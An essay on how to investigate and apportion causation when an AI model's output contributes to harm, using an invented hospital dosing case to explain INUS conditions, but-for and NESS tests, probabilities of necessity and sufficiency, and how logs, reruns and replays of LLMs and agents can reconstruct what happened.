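# Necessary but insufficient causes in AI incidents: investigating, apportioning and reporting harm that a model's output helped to bring about

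## Can a model's output be necessary for a harm without being sufficient for it?

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour of an AI system contributes to harm. Often the system is only one of several causes. For example, a model may produce a wrong answer, somebody may rely on it, and a safeguard that should have stopped the mistake may be missing. Investigators, courts and regulators then have to decide what part the model played in the harm, using ideas about causation that philosophers and lawyers worked out long before language models existed.

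Like almost every ordinary cause, a model's output can be necessary for a harm without being sufficient for it. A dropped match needs dry conditions to start a forest fire, but people still rightly say that the match started it. That an output could not have caused a harm alone is therefore no evidence that it did not help to cause it.

A condition is necessary for a harm if, in the circumstances, that particular harm would not have happened without it. A condition is sufficient if it would have brought about the harm whatever else was true. Hardly anything is sufficient by itself, but several conditions can be sufficient together even if none of them is sufficient alone.

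Both definitions concern a single event, unlike general statements such as "smoking causes cancer". In *Causal AI*, an essay on the law of compensation for wrongful harm, Wagner (2024) distinguishes whether a type of act tends to cause a type of harm from whether a particular act caused a particular harm. The answers can differ. A model with a poor record on drug doses may have had nothing to do with a particular overdose, and an output may have been necessary for a patient's overdose even though the model that produced it has an excellent record.

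### The dosing case

In this invented and deliberately simple example, a doctor asks a hospital's language model how much of a drug to give a patient. The model's answer is ten times the right dose (M). Hospital rules require the doctor to check the figure against an independent source, but she doesn't (C). The pharmacy's software has an alarm for doses outside the usual range, but somebody switched it off weeks ago (A). The pharmacy sends up the drug, a nurse gives it, and the patient comes to harm.

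Suppose also that the doctor would have prescribed the right dose if the model had supplied it, that the check would have exposed the error, and that a working alarm would have blocked the order. Then, leaving other sources of overdose aside for the moment, the harm (H) follows a simple rule:

H = M and C and A

The three conditions can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the patient is harmed in only one, when the output is wrong, the check is omitted and the alarm is disabled. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the overdose. Each is therefore necessary but not sufficient alone, and the three together are sufficient.

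The legal philosopher Michael Moore has argued that omissions are not things and so cannot cause anything, which would take C, an omission, off the list of causes. Gardner, in *Causation in the Law*, replies that this depends on a narrow idea of what counts as a thing, and that the law in any case deals in facts, such as the fact that a driver was negligent, rather than in bare events. The dispute makes little difference to the model's position, because M would stay on the list even if Moore were right.

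### Mackie's INUS condition

The usual name for a cause of this kind comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), he imagines a house fire that experts conclude was caused by an electrical short-circuit. They cannot mean that the short-circuit was necessary for a house fire, because an overturned oil stove might also have started one. They also cannot mean that it was sufficient, because the house would not have burned if there had been nothing inflammable nearby, or if there had been a good sprinkler in the right spot.

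On Mackie's account, they mean that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions (including inflammable material, the absence of a sprinkler and no doubt others) that were together sufficient for the fire, and that the other conditions would not have produced the fire without it. The set was not necessary, since other sets could also have produced the fire. The short-circuit was therefore an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", or an INUS condition, after the initials of the four adjectives.

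M fits the definition. The full rule for harm of this kind is longer than the one above:

H = (M and C and A) or Y

Here Y stands for every other route to the same injury, such as a doctor misplacing a decimal point unaided or a nurse misprogramming a pump. On Mackie's analysis, anyone who asserts that M caused H is usually making four claims: that M belongs to some sufficient set of this sort, that M happened, that the rest of its set was in place, and that no sufficient set without M was also in place. An investigator can be wrong about any of these. For instance, if the doctor had written down the tenfold dose before she consulted the model, the last claim fails, and the unqualified statement that the output caused the harm becomes doubtful.

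The claim does not require anyone to list all the other conditions in the set, or all the other routes in Y, which helps when investigating an AI system. Mackie compares this to knowing that there is someone at the door without knowing who it is. Likewise, engineers may have no idea why the model produced that figure, but this has no bearing on whether M caused the overdose.

### Necessary in the circumstances

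Mackie's experts deny that the short-circuit was necessary for a fire, while M counts as necessary for the patient's injury. These statements do not conflict, because "necessary" has a different meaning in each. M was necessary on that ward on that day because none of the other routes in Y was open. It is not necessary for overdoses in general, since patients received tenfold overdoses before language models existed.

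Some causes are also necessary in the general sense. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus, without which no one gets yellow fever. Such causes are exceptional, and the law does not require a cause to be necessary in this sense. According to Honoré's entry on *Causation in the Law* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers take "necessary" and "sufficient" to refer to the particular circumstances in issue. They ask what was necessary for this person's death on this occasion. A developer who objects that the overdose "could have happened without any AI" is addressing whether AI is necessary for overdoses in general, when the investigator asked whether the model's output was necessary for this one.

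An output can also be necessary in the circumstances when it led to the harm by more than one path. Mackie describes a cricketer, both wicket-keeper and good batsman, who is injured during a match. He cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but the injury caused both, so it was necessary for the defeat. The same would hold if the model's wrong figure had gone separately into a prescription and into a pump's settings, each enough to harm the patient.

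"Sufficient" also has a relative sense. Mackie sums up his account, roughly, by saying that a cause is often necessary *and sufficient* in the circumstances. With the check omitted and the alarm off, M was enough to produce the harm. But the omitted check was also enough given M and A, and the disabled alarm was enough given M and C. All three conditions are sufficient in this relative sense, so a hospital cannot use it to single out the model.

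### What "did not determine the harm" can mean

A developer might accept all this and still insist that the output "did not determine" what happened to the patient. That could mean at least three different things, all of which could be true of the dosing case even though the output was a cause.

Calling a model's output insufficient for a harm may mean only that other conditions were also needed, as they were with the short-circuit. Honoré likewise notes that in most legal contexts, conduct need only be one of the causes of a harm to make someone responsible for all of it.

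Perhaps more often, people who use the phrase have the doctor in mind. The model did not force her to prescribe anything, and she could have checked or distrusted its figure but chose not to. Her choice was free, but it still depended on the model's output. She prescribed that dose because the model supplied it, and the example stipulates that she would have prescribed correctly if the output had been correct.

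Real decisions are messier than the example, and here the claim that the output was necessary can fail. Honoré points out that advice can contribute to a decision when nobody can show that the person would have decided differently without it. A doctor who half-remembered the wrong dose, saw it on a colleague's notes and then got it from the model had several reasons, and it may be impossible to say which of them she could have done without. One response is the NESS test, which asks whether the advice was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the decision. (Courts do sometimes treat a person's later decision as ending an earlier party's liability. That is a limit on who answers for a harm, and it only matters once the earlier party is among the causes.)

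The remaining claim is that the outcome depended partly on chance. Not every patient who receives a tenfold overdose suffers lasting injury. Chance also affects the model's output, since language models usually generate text by random sampling, so the same question might have produced a correct answer a minute later.

In *Causality and Determination*, Anscombe (1971) argued that a cause need not make its effect inevitable, contrary to what many philosophers had assumed. In her everyday example, someone has a single contact with a person who has a contagious disease, and then falls ill. Everyone supposes that the contact was the source, although a doctor asked beforehand could only have answered "maybe you will, maybe not". She adds a harder case from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter beside some radioactive material. Nothing settles in advance whether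 the counter will reach the reading that sets off the bomb, but if it does, nobody doubts what caused the explosion.

David Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, uses a similar bomb, connected to a randomizer. Setting the randomizer to a low probability makes your act less likely to cause an explosion, but if the bomb goes off, you caused it. So an overdose that injures only a few of the patients who receive it is still a cause of the injury in those few.

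Chance weakens the word "necessary", though. If the patient had a small risk of the same injury even on the right dose, the injury might have happened without the wrong output. Lewis proposes that it is enough if the effect would have been much less probable without the cause. By "much less" he means smaller by a large factor, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% counts just as a fall from 100% to 10% does.

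Some philosophers object that a raised probability shows only that the act was *probably* a cause, because perhaps the effect would have happened anyway. Lewis answers that this assumes a hidden fact about what would have happened, and that if the world is truly chancy, there may be no such fact. The disagreement is hard to settle, but it matters little when the right dose carries almost no risk of the injury. It matters much more when the patient was already likely to suffer the same harm.

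### Causes and background conditions

One objection to treating every necessary condition as a cause is that the list of causes gets very long. Without electricity, the hospital's model would not have run or produced the wrong output, and the patient would be well. By the same reasoning, the causes include the illness that put the patient in hospital and the chemist who discovered the drug. A test that treats the power supply as equal to a tenfold dosing error therefore seems useless.

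The best-known answer comes from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in their 1959 book, also called *Causation in the Law*. They held that ordinary speakers, and courts with them, distinguish causes from "mere conditions". Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, reconstructs their account. To count as a cause, a necessary factor has to be either a voluntary human act or something abnormal, meaning something outside the usual state or working of the thing in question. When an arsonist burns down a house, the lighting of the fire is a cause and the oxygen in the air is a mere condition. In a laboratory designed to be free of oxygen, the oxygen becomes a cause. (Hart and Honoré add that certain later acts and coincidences can cancel a factor's claim to be a cause.)

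This deals with the electricity, but it also makes the answer depend on who is asking, as Hart and Honoré accepted. In their example of a famine in India, a peasant may name the drought as the cause, while a world food authority names the government's failure to build up reserves. Answers can differ in the same way in the dosing case. The ward staff have got used to the silent alarm, so to them the wrong output was the unusual event that day. To a regulator comparing hospitals, the disabled alarm is unusual. The developer, who expects a certain rate of wrong answers from any language model, will point to the omitted check. The developer's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "normal", since an error can be statistically normal for a product and still fall short of the standard that the product is supposed to meet.

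Lipton doubts that abnormality is the right criterion, because many causes are normal, as when sunlight warms a rock or pneumonia kills an elderly person. He prefers to ask whether a factor made the effect more likely, and he supports this with a case that Hart and Honoré themselves discuss. A driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at an intersection. Without the earlier speeding the car would not have reached the intersection at that moment, so the speeding was necessary for the collision, yet nobody would call it a cause. Not everything necessary for a harm is therefore a cause of it. The same exception would cover a model whose slow but correct answer delayed a patient's discharge until just before a ceiling collapsed. It does not apply to M, because a tenfold dosing error makes an overdose far more likely.

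John Stuart Mill rejected the distinction between causes and conditions more than a century before Hart and Honoré defended it. In Honoré's summary, Mill held that the cause is all the conditions an outcome requires, and that singling out one of them reflects the speaker's purpose and has no basis in the causal facts. When a chairman's casting vote carries a motion, people trace the result to the chairman, although that vote counted no more than any other on the winning side. They single it out to stress the chairman's responsibility. Gardner reports a modern version of the objection, that Hart and Honoré described how people talk about causes but did not address causation itself.

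Mill seems right that the electricity and the output stand in the same basic relation to the harm. But he shows only that selecting among conditions needs a stated purpose, not that it is pointless. Mackie offers a way to state that purpose. He argues that every causal question is asked within a "causal field", a range of cases in which the effect sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't, and that a cause has to mark the difference between them. If we ask why this patient suffered an overdose today and not yesterday, M is part of the answer, but the electricity is not, because it was on both days. If we ask why this wrong output injured someone when wrong outputs on other wards did not, the answer is the omitted check and the disabled alarm. M is not part of it, because every case in the comparison had a wrong output. Two investigators who name different causes may have compared different cases,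 so each report should state which comparison its author made.

### Cause, fault, share and reporting duty

Establishing that M was a cause does not establish that anyone was at fault. Honoré writes in his entry that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility for it. Employers, for example, are responsible for harm that their employees do, even though they did not cause it themselves. A person who does cause harm is liable only if the conduct was unlawful or of a kind to which the law attaches liability, and a negligence claim has to connect the harm with the negligent aspect of the conduct. If a motorist drove a Mercedes at sixty miles an hour through a built-up area, the speed may be relevant, but the make of the car probably is not. A patient suing the model's developer for negligence would similarly have to show a specific failing, such as releasing a dosing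 tool without testing it on doses, and link that failing to the overdose. Under strict liability, as Wagner explains, the law does not require fault, so liability depends more on the finding of causation.

The number of necessary causes does not determine what share of the loss each party bears, so three necessary causes do not imply three equal shares. Moore's later entry on *Causation in the Law* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the ordinary case, in which several causes are "individually necessary and only jointly sufficient" for a harm, and reports that Anglo-American courts commonly hold each wrongdoer liable for the whole harm. Dividing the loss among the wrongdoers then requires a separate rule.

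Whether someone must report the incident depends on the wording of the reporting rule, especially how close a link it requires between the system and the harm. A hospital or developer may have to report long before anyone has settled who was at fault or each party's share of responsibility, and even if it turns out that nobody was at fault.

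## How can an investigator find out whether the output was necessary?

The dosing case stipulates what the doctor would have done given the right figure, but a real investigator has to find this out. The usual method is the but-for test, under which the output was necessary if the harm would not have happened without it. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardner notes that lawyers often present this as a test for causation rather than a definition of it, much as a doctor recognises an illness by its spots although the illness does not consist of them. The test works well in everyday cases but gives wrong answers when two causes were each enough for the harm.

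The test has four steps. The investigator specifies the harm to be explained, imagines the events without the output, decides what to put in its place, and judges what would have followed. The third step matters because the doctor would still have had a patient who needed a dose, and would have got a figure from somewhere else. It is easy to overlook because "without the output" sounds like a complete description of a situation.

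### Choosing the replacement

In the dosing case, at least five things could take the place of the wrong figure, and they lead to different results.

| Replacement | What would have followed | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The correct dose | The doctor prescribes it and the patient is unharmed | Was the output defective in a way that mattered? |
| A refusal to answer | She looks the dose up, asks someone or relies on memory | Should the system answer dosing questions at all? |
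| No model in the hospital | She works as she did before the hospital bought it | Should the hospital have deployed the system? |
| Another model | The same overdose, if that model makes the same error | Should the hospital have chosen a different product? |
| A web search | Whatever the page she opens would have led her to do | Did the system add anything to public information? |

A claim that the product was defective calls for a comparison with the output that a sound system would have given. Since a negligence claim has to link the harm to the negligent aspect of the conduct, the right comparison for a careless motorist is with the same motorist driving carefully, and not with an empty road. For the same reason, a developer cannot answer a defect claim by showing that a rival model gives the same tenfold dose. If two products share a defect, it is still a defect. (A sound output need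 not be a correct dose, however. If the developer sold the system for drafting letters, it may be a refusal.)

Whether the hospital should have deployed the system is a different question. Answering it requires comparing the model with the hospital's alternative, its old routine of handbooks, pharmacists and memory, which also produced overdoses. A comparison with perfect answers would make every product look harmful, since every product makes some errors.

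### Describing the harm

The answer also depends on how specifically the investigator describes the harm. Suppose that, without a model, the doctor would have relied on her memory and prescribed three times the correct dose. That dose would have damaged the patient's kidneys, but only the tenfold dose would have made them fail. Compared with no system, the output was necessary for "kidney failure" but not for "kidney damage".

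Almost everything is necessary for a harm that is described very finely. For example, the lift that delayed the nurse was necessary for "kidney failure that began at ten past three". Nothing is necessary for a harm described as coarsely as "the patient dies sooner or later". Gardner's account suggests a level of detail between these, because what matters to a court is that someone was injured in a way the law recognises. An investigator should therefore take the description from the claim or the reporting rule that prompted the inquiry, and write it down before trying out replacements. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the description to get the result somebody wants. When an output made a lesser harm worse, the report can say that the damage would have happened anyway but the kidney failure would not.

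### Three links that need different evidence

With the harm and the replacement fixed, the investigator still has to judge what would have followed. This involves three questions, which people often run together:

- Would the model produce this output again, under the same or slightly different conditions?
- Would the doctor have prescribed the overdose without the output?
- Did the overdose cause the injury, or would the patient have suffered it on the right dose?

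Engineers can study the model, but they have no special knowledge of the doctor. Neither they nor the doctor's colleagues can settle the medical question, which requires blood levels, earlier test results and knowledge of the drug.

A log can prove that the model gave the wrong dose. If an engineer asks the model again and gets the right one, this does not show that the original output was harmless or that the doctor invented it. Reruns are still useful because they show whether the error is rare or regular, which matters to a defect claim, and let the investigator look for causes of the output, such as a badly worded instruction.

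### What logs and reruns can show

A rerun is informative only if it starts from what the model received during the incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that incident reports give the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices). They also want developers and deployers to keep complete records of inputs and outputs, including any outside documents and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In the dosing case, the log might show that the software had inserted a drug handbook page containing a misprint, and that the model had copied it. The output would still be a cause of the overdose, but the investigator would also have to test the misprint as a cause.

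These records may not exist for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. If an injury is discovered after two months, the investigator may have no log to replay.

Many providers let customers "pin" a version so that the same model should answer every time, but pinning does not prove that it does. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a hosted model. They compared the probabilities returned for the first word of the answer over more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so the problem varies by provider.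 Their method cannot tell a new model from new hardware or software. Either change matters to an investigator, because the system that answers today may not be the one that answered the doctor.

Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. Some of this variation comes from the random sampling of tokens (words or parts of words). Engineers can turn sampling off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token. But in an experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 requests at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" still produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The main reason was varying load on the server. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch,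 which depends on the load, changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences that can change which token is most likely. After the lab's engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts were the same.

A hospital that runs its own model can therefore make its answers reproducible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that setting a seed for each request achieves this even when the temperature is above zero, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Answers from hosted models are harder to reproduce. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) re-sent identical requests with identical seeds to one hosted model and reproduced none of four answers, but they reproduced all 34 on a system they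 controlled. Four calls are very few, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to archive the raw outputs and not to treat temperature zero as a guarantee of reproducibility. This is sensible advice for hospitals too.

If exact reproduction is impossible, the investigator can send the logged input many times and report how often the wrong dose appears. If the error does not appear in 100 reruns, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, high enough that a hospital asking thousands of dosing questions would see it regularly. A few hundred reruns in the week of the incident are better evidence than several thousand a year later, because the model's answers may change over time. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out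 that repeated sampling assumes a stable distribution of answers. If the distribution shifts during sampling, more samples do not necessarily make the estimate more reliable.

### What this answer would have been

Resampling gives a rate, while the but-for test is about a single event. Suppose the hospital's system prompt did not include an instruction to quote doses from the hospital's handbook. Rerunning the model with and without that instruction shows how much it lowers the error rate, but not whether it would have prevented this particular error.

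In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) separate the model's calculation from the randomness in sampling. A language model gives every possible next token a score. If we add to each score a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution and take the token with the highest total, each token has the same probability of being chosen as in ordinary sampling. All the randomness is in these added numbers, so we can hold them fixed and change something else.

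In an invented example, the model scores "5 mg" at 2.0 and "50 mg" at 1.0, and the random numbers added to those scores are 0.3 and 1.8. The totals are 2.3 and 2.8, so the model writes "50 mg", as it would in about 27% of reruns. Suppose that including the missing instruction would have changed the scores to 3.0 and 0.5. With the same random numbers, the totals would have been 3.3 and 2.3, and the model would have written "5 mg", so the omission was necessary for this error. If the instruction had only raised the score of "5 mg" to 2.2, the error rate would have dropped to about 23%, but the model would still have written "50 mg" here.

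Replaying the model with a changed input requires the random numbers from the original run. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which uses this technique to produce altered versions of student essays, describes recording the numbers and reusing them in the replay. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) regenerates them during the replay. If nobody kept the numbers, the algorithm of Ravfogel and colleagues draws random numbers that fit the text the model wrote, which gives a range of possible answers instead of one.

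Two sampling procedures can match on every rate that reruns could measure and still differ on what a given answer would have been. Ravfogel and colleagues accept this, and defend the Gumbel procedure mainly as simple and well established. The result therefore depends partly on an assumption, unless the provider's server samples in this way and logs the random numbers. In the Ravfogel experiments, an edit meant only to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in a model's knowledge also changed its continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, by 10 to 15% on a measure of how many edits separate two texts. So an engineer who tries to remove only the defect from a model, to see what a sound one would have written, has probably changed other things too.

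### Replaying an agent's run

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions. For example, a hospital's agent might look up the patient's weight, open the drug's page, calculate the dose and send the order itself. If the order is wrong, the investigator wants to know which step the failure depended on.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose actually running the but-for test. The investigator restores the agent to its state just before the suspect step, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the agent continue. They argue that the methods people often use, reading the transcript or having another model read it, cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, lists five possible changes: an investigator can sample the agent's decision again, force a different action, alter the result that a tool returned, edit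 the earlier history, or swap in another model from that point on. These correspond closely to the replacements in the dosing case. *CausalFlow* (2026) similarly replaces a step, reruns the steps after it, and scores whether the failure becomes a success.

Chance makes such replays harder to interpret. If we rerun an early, harmless step, the agent also makes all its later decisions again, including the one that went wrong, so the harmless step seems to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. Shah validated this method only on artificial examples with a known answer, where it worked.

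*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) accounts for chance by comparing each repair with a placebo. It gave 13 models 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop and asked them to find the decisive mistake in each run and replace one action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and, as the placebo, five times from its original action at the same step. The score is the difference between the two success rates, which removes the successes that would have happened anyway. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but for five of the failures no model found a replacement that worked. However, a repair can succeed at a step other than the one where the mistake was made. In the dosing case, inserting a check against the handbook would prevent the overdose, but it would not show that the model's figure was right.

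Investigators will also find it hard to be sure that a replay starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five replays of each state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every replay matched the original run. An investigator should therefore compare a replay with an unedited continuation of the original run, not just with another replay. The effect on real incidents is unknown, because the final grade was the same throughout and no language model was involved.

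### Evidence about the person

Unlike an agent, the doctor can't go back to an earlier state. She now knows that the figure was wrong and that the patient was hurt, and rerunning the model can't tell us what she would have prescribed without its output.

The prescriber's own account is evidence, but she gives it with hindsight and may have a strong interest in the answer. Records made before anyone knew of the injury are better. The ordering system may show whether she entered the model's figure unchanged, and how quickly. Past prescriptions show what dose of this drug she used before the hospital had a model and on days when it was out of service. The output was probably not necessary if she had already typed the tenfold dose into a draft order, but it probably was necessary if she had prescribed the right dose 30 times from memory.

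When such records are thin, the hospital could give other doctors realistic cases, some with the wrong figure and some without it, and count the overdoses they prescribe in each set. This gives rates for a group, and the investigator needs some further reasoning to draw a conclusion about one doctor and one patient.

### Probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two probabilities that help answer this question, and Tian and Pearl (2013) set them out in *Probabilities of Causation*. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the effect would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither was present. PN concerns a particular event that has already happened, which is also how legal systems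 understand causation, according to Wagner. PS concerns what the cause would do in cases where no harm has occurred yet.

Suppose that doctors prescribe the overdose in 300 of 1,000 cases with the wrong output and in 20 of 1,000 cases without it. Under two assumptions explained below, we get:

PN = (0.30 − 0.02) / 0.30 = 0.93

PS = (0.30 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.29

If about 20 of the 300 overdoses would have happened anyway, the other 280, or 93%, happened only because of the wrong output. To calculate PS, we start with the 980 cases that went well without the wrong output. The wrong output would have turned 280 of them, or 29%, into overdoses. So the output was very probably necessary for the overdose but far from sufficient, mostly because 70% of the doctors who saw the figure did not prescribe it.

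These figures cover only the link between the output and the prescription, so the link between the prescription and the injury needs its own rates. If half of the patients who receive the overdose are injured in this way, compared with 1% of those on the right dose, the same formula gives (0.50 − 0.01) / 0.50 = 0.98. For a patient who received the overdose and was injured, we can multiply the two results to get about 0.91, provided that the doctors most easily misled by a wrong figure don't tend to have unusually vulnerable patients.

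### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume no confounding, meaning that the cases with and without the wrong output were otherwise alike. They also assume monotonicity, which here means that the wrong output never prevents an overdose.

The estimates in the example would change little if monotonicity failed. It could fail if a doctor about to make a slip of her own saw an absurd figure, became suspicious and looked the dose up. Tian and Pearl show that without monotonicity, PN is at least the value given by the formula. In the example, PN then lies between 0.93 and 1, and PS between 0.29 and 0.31. PN could exceed 0.93 because, if the wrong output prevented some overdoses, fewer than 20 of the 300 would have happened anyway.

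Confounding is much more serious. A model probably makes more errors with unusual drugs, and so do doctors working alone. The 2% rate might then come mostly from easy cases and tell us little about the hard ones. To correct for this, the investigator needs both the hospital's records and an experiment in which chance decides who sees the wrong output. Write r for the overall overdose rate in the records, a for the share of all recorded cases with both the wrong output and an overdose, and b for the share with neither. Let r₀ be the overdose rate when the experimenters show nobody the wrong output, and r₁ the rate when they show it to everybody. The bounds are then:

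max(0, (r − r₀) / a) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − r₀ − b) / a)

max(0, (r₁ − r) / b) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, (r₁ − a) / b)

Suppose that the 2,000 cases above are the hospital's records, so that r is 0.16, a is 0.15 and b is 0.49. In an experiment on the same mix of cases, doctors who never see the wrong output prescribe an overdose 6% of the time. PN is then at least (0.16 − 0.06) / 0.15, or 0.67, and could be as high as 1. The minimum is 0.67 because a 6% rate over all cases and a 2% rate in the easy half imply a 10% rate in the hard half, so 100 of the 300 overdoses, rather than 20, might have happened anyway. If monotonicity holds, PN is exactly 0.67.

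If an investigator has only the records or only the experiment, and assumes nothing about confounding, PN could be anything from 0 to 1. Partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can narrow the range, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to use that knowledge.

### More likely than not

Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. For factual cause, this suggests asking whether PN is above 0.5. Epidemiologists call the ratio of the two rates the relative risk, which in the example is 0.30 / 0.02 = 15. If there is no confounding, PN is at least 1 − 1/(relative risk), so it is above 0.5 whenever the relative risk is above 2. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used this threshold.

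A relative risk of 1.5 guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 0.33, but without monotonicity the true value could be much higher. So a developer can't show that the output was probably unnecessary just by showing that its model raised the risk by only 50%.

Many people feel that no such number can prove an individual case, because the patient's claim is about only one doctor. The 93% applies equally to all 300 overdoses, including the 20 or so that would have happened anyway, so a court that relied on it alone would find for the patient in every one.

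I think the objection is right that group rates are incomplete, but they are still evidence about the individual. Testimony that this doctor "would have looked it up" also relies on general beliefs about how people like her behave. It is better to use rates from cases that resemble hers more closely, and to let specific evidence override them. If doctors with her experience make the error unaided in only 5 of 1,000 cases, and the wrong figure misleads them as often as it does others, PN rises to 0.98. The draft order with the tenfold dose already in it would bring PN close to zero, whatever the rates are.

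Tian and Pearl give an example of how much the choice of group can matter. Mr. A has died after taking a drug, and his family sues the manufacturer. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients assigned the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who were not, so the simple formula gives a PN of only 0.125. The family replies that Mr. A, unlike the patients in the trial, chose to take the drug. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. These figures seem to favour the manufacturer even more, but combining them with the trial data gives a PN of 1. The trial implies that 14 in 1,000 of all patients would die without the drug. The non-users who died account for all of those deaths (28 of 2,000 patients), so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers, and real data will rarely be so decisive. Still, the family's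 objection that the trial did not fit Mr. A was a good reason to look for more data, and the additional data were also group rates.

### Why chatbot cases mostly lack such rates

A hospital could collect the figures in the dosing example by matching the model's logs with its own prescriptions. For general-purpose chatbots, usually nobody has all the counts needed. Public incident databases lack them because, as Ezell and colleagues explain, they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they contain harms that somebody noticed but not the much larger number of conversations that ended without harm.

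The provider has the conversations but seldom knows what users did afterwards, while hospitals and coroners see the injuries but often don't know whether the person had consulted a chatbot. Confounding is likely to be severe, because people choose what to ask. Those who ask a chatbot about stopping their medication may already be more inclined to stop, so a higher rate of harm among them would not show that the answers were responsible. The provider may also have replaced the model before anyone finishes counting the cases. A family that sues over a chatbot's advice will therefore usually have to rely on the conversation, on what the person had said and done before it, and on how soon afterwards the person acted.

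## What if the harm would have happened anyway?

Suppose that the doctor in the dosing case had also read a printed dose table on the ward wall, and that a misprint in it gave the same tenfold dose as the model. (The hospital's rules do not accept the table as an independent check, so she has still omitted the check.) Either figure alone would have led her to prescribe the overdose. If T stands for the misprinted table, the rule for the harm becomes:

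H = (M or T) and C and A

The model's answer and the table each gave the tenfold dose, so if either had been absent, the other would still have led to the overdose. Both wrong figures therefore fail the but-for test, while the omitted check and the disabled alarm pass it. An investigator who used only this test would have to report that neither figure contributed to the overdose.

This is overdetermination, because two causes were present and each was enough to complete a sufficient set. Gardner's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of two hunters who shoot a third through the heart at the same moment and two arsonists whose fires reach a house together. The but-for test finds that neither hunter caused the death, and Gardner treats such results as false negatives, because they would mean that nobody caused it. Mackie suggested saving the test by applying it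 to both events at once, as a "cluster". Gardner objects that hunters who don't know of each other do nothing together, and the same is true of the model's developer and the table's publisher.

Before accepting that a case is overdetermined, an investigator should check that either error alone would have caused the harm. If the model had given the right dose, the doctor would have had two figures that differed by a factor of ten, and many doctors would have stopped to find out which was right. If she would have done so, both errors were necessary for the overdose. The rule above holds only if she would have followed the table even when the model contradicted it, or if the wrong answer should be compared with no answer instead of the right one.

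Defenders of the but-for test sometimes argue that without a given cause, the harm would have been different. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, consider a man who is shot just as the poison in his tea takes effect. Without the bullet he would still have died, but he would not have bled. They reject the argument because almost anything, like the lift that delayed the nurse, is necessary for a harm described in such detail. Even if the argument were sound, it would not help in the dosing case, where both sources lead to the same prescription and injury.

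### A cause held in reserve

In a second variant, the doctor asks the model first and would check the table only if the model gave no answer. The model gives her the tenfold dose, so she never looks at the table. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the harm before another can. The model's answer is the only wrong figure she sees, but without it she would have used the table and prescribed the same overdose.

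That last step assumes that the model would otherwise have given no answer. If it had instead given the correct answer, the doctor would have prescribed the right dose without opening the table, so M passes the but-for test. The difficulty therefore doesn't arise when the claim is that the model's answer was defective, only when the question is whether the system should have answered at all.

### The NESS test

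The best-known remedy is the NESS test, which the American legal scholar Richard Wright developed from Hart and Honoré's work and named in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). The letters stand for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An investigator can apply it in three steps:

1. List the conditions that were actually present.
2. Choose from the list a set that was sufficient for the harm.
3. Remove the suspected cause from the set. If what remains is no longer sufficient, the suspected cause was a cause.

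With both wrong figures in front of the doctor, the list is M, T, C and A. The set {M, C, A} was sufficient for the overdose and {C, A} was not, so M was a cause. By the same reasoning, the set {T, C, A} shows that the table was a cause too. M is not necessary for the larger set {M, T, C, A} to be sufficient, but a cause has to be necessary to only one sufficient set.

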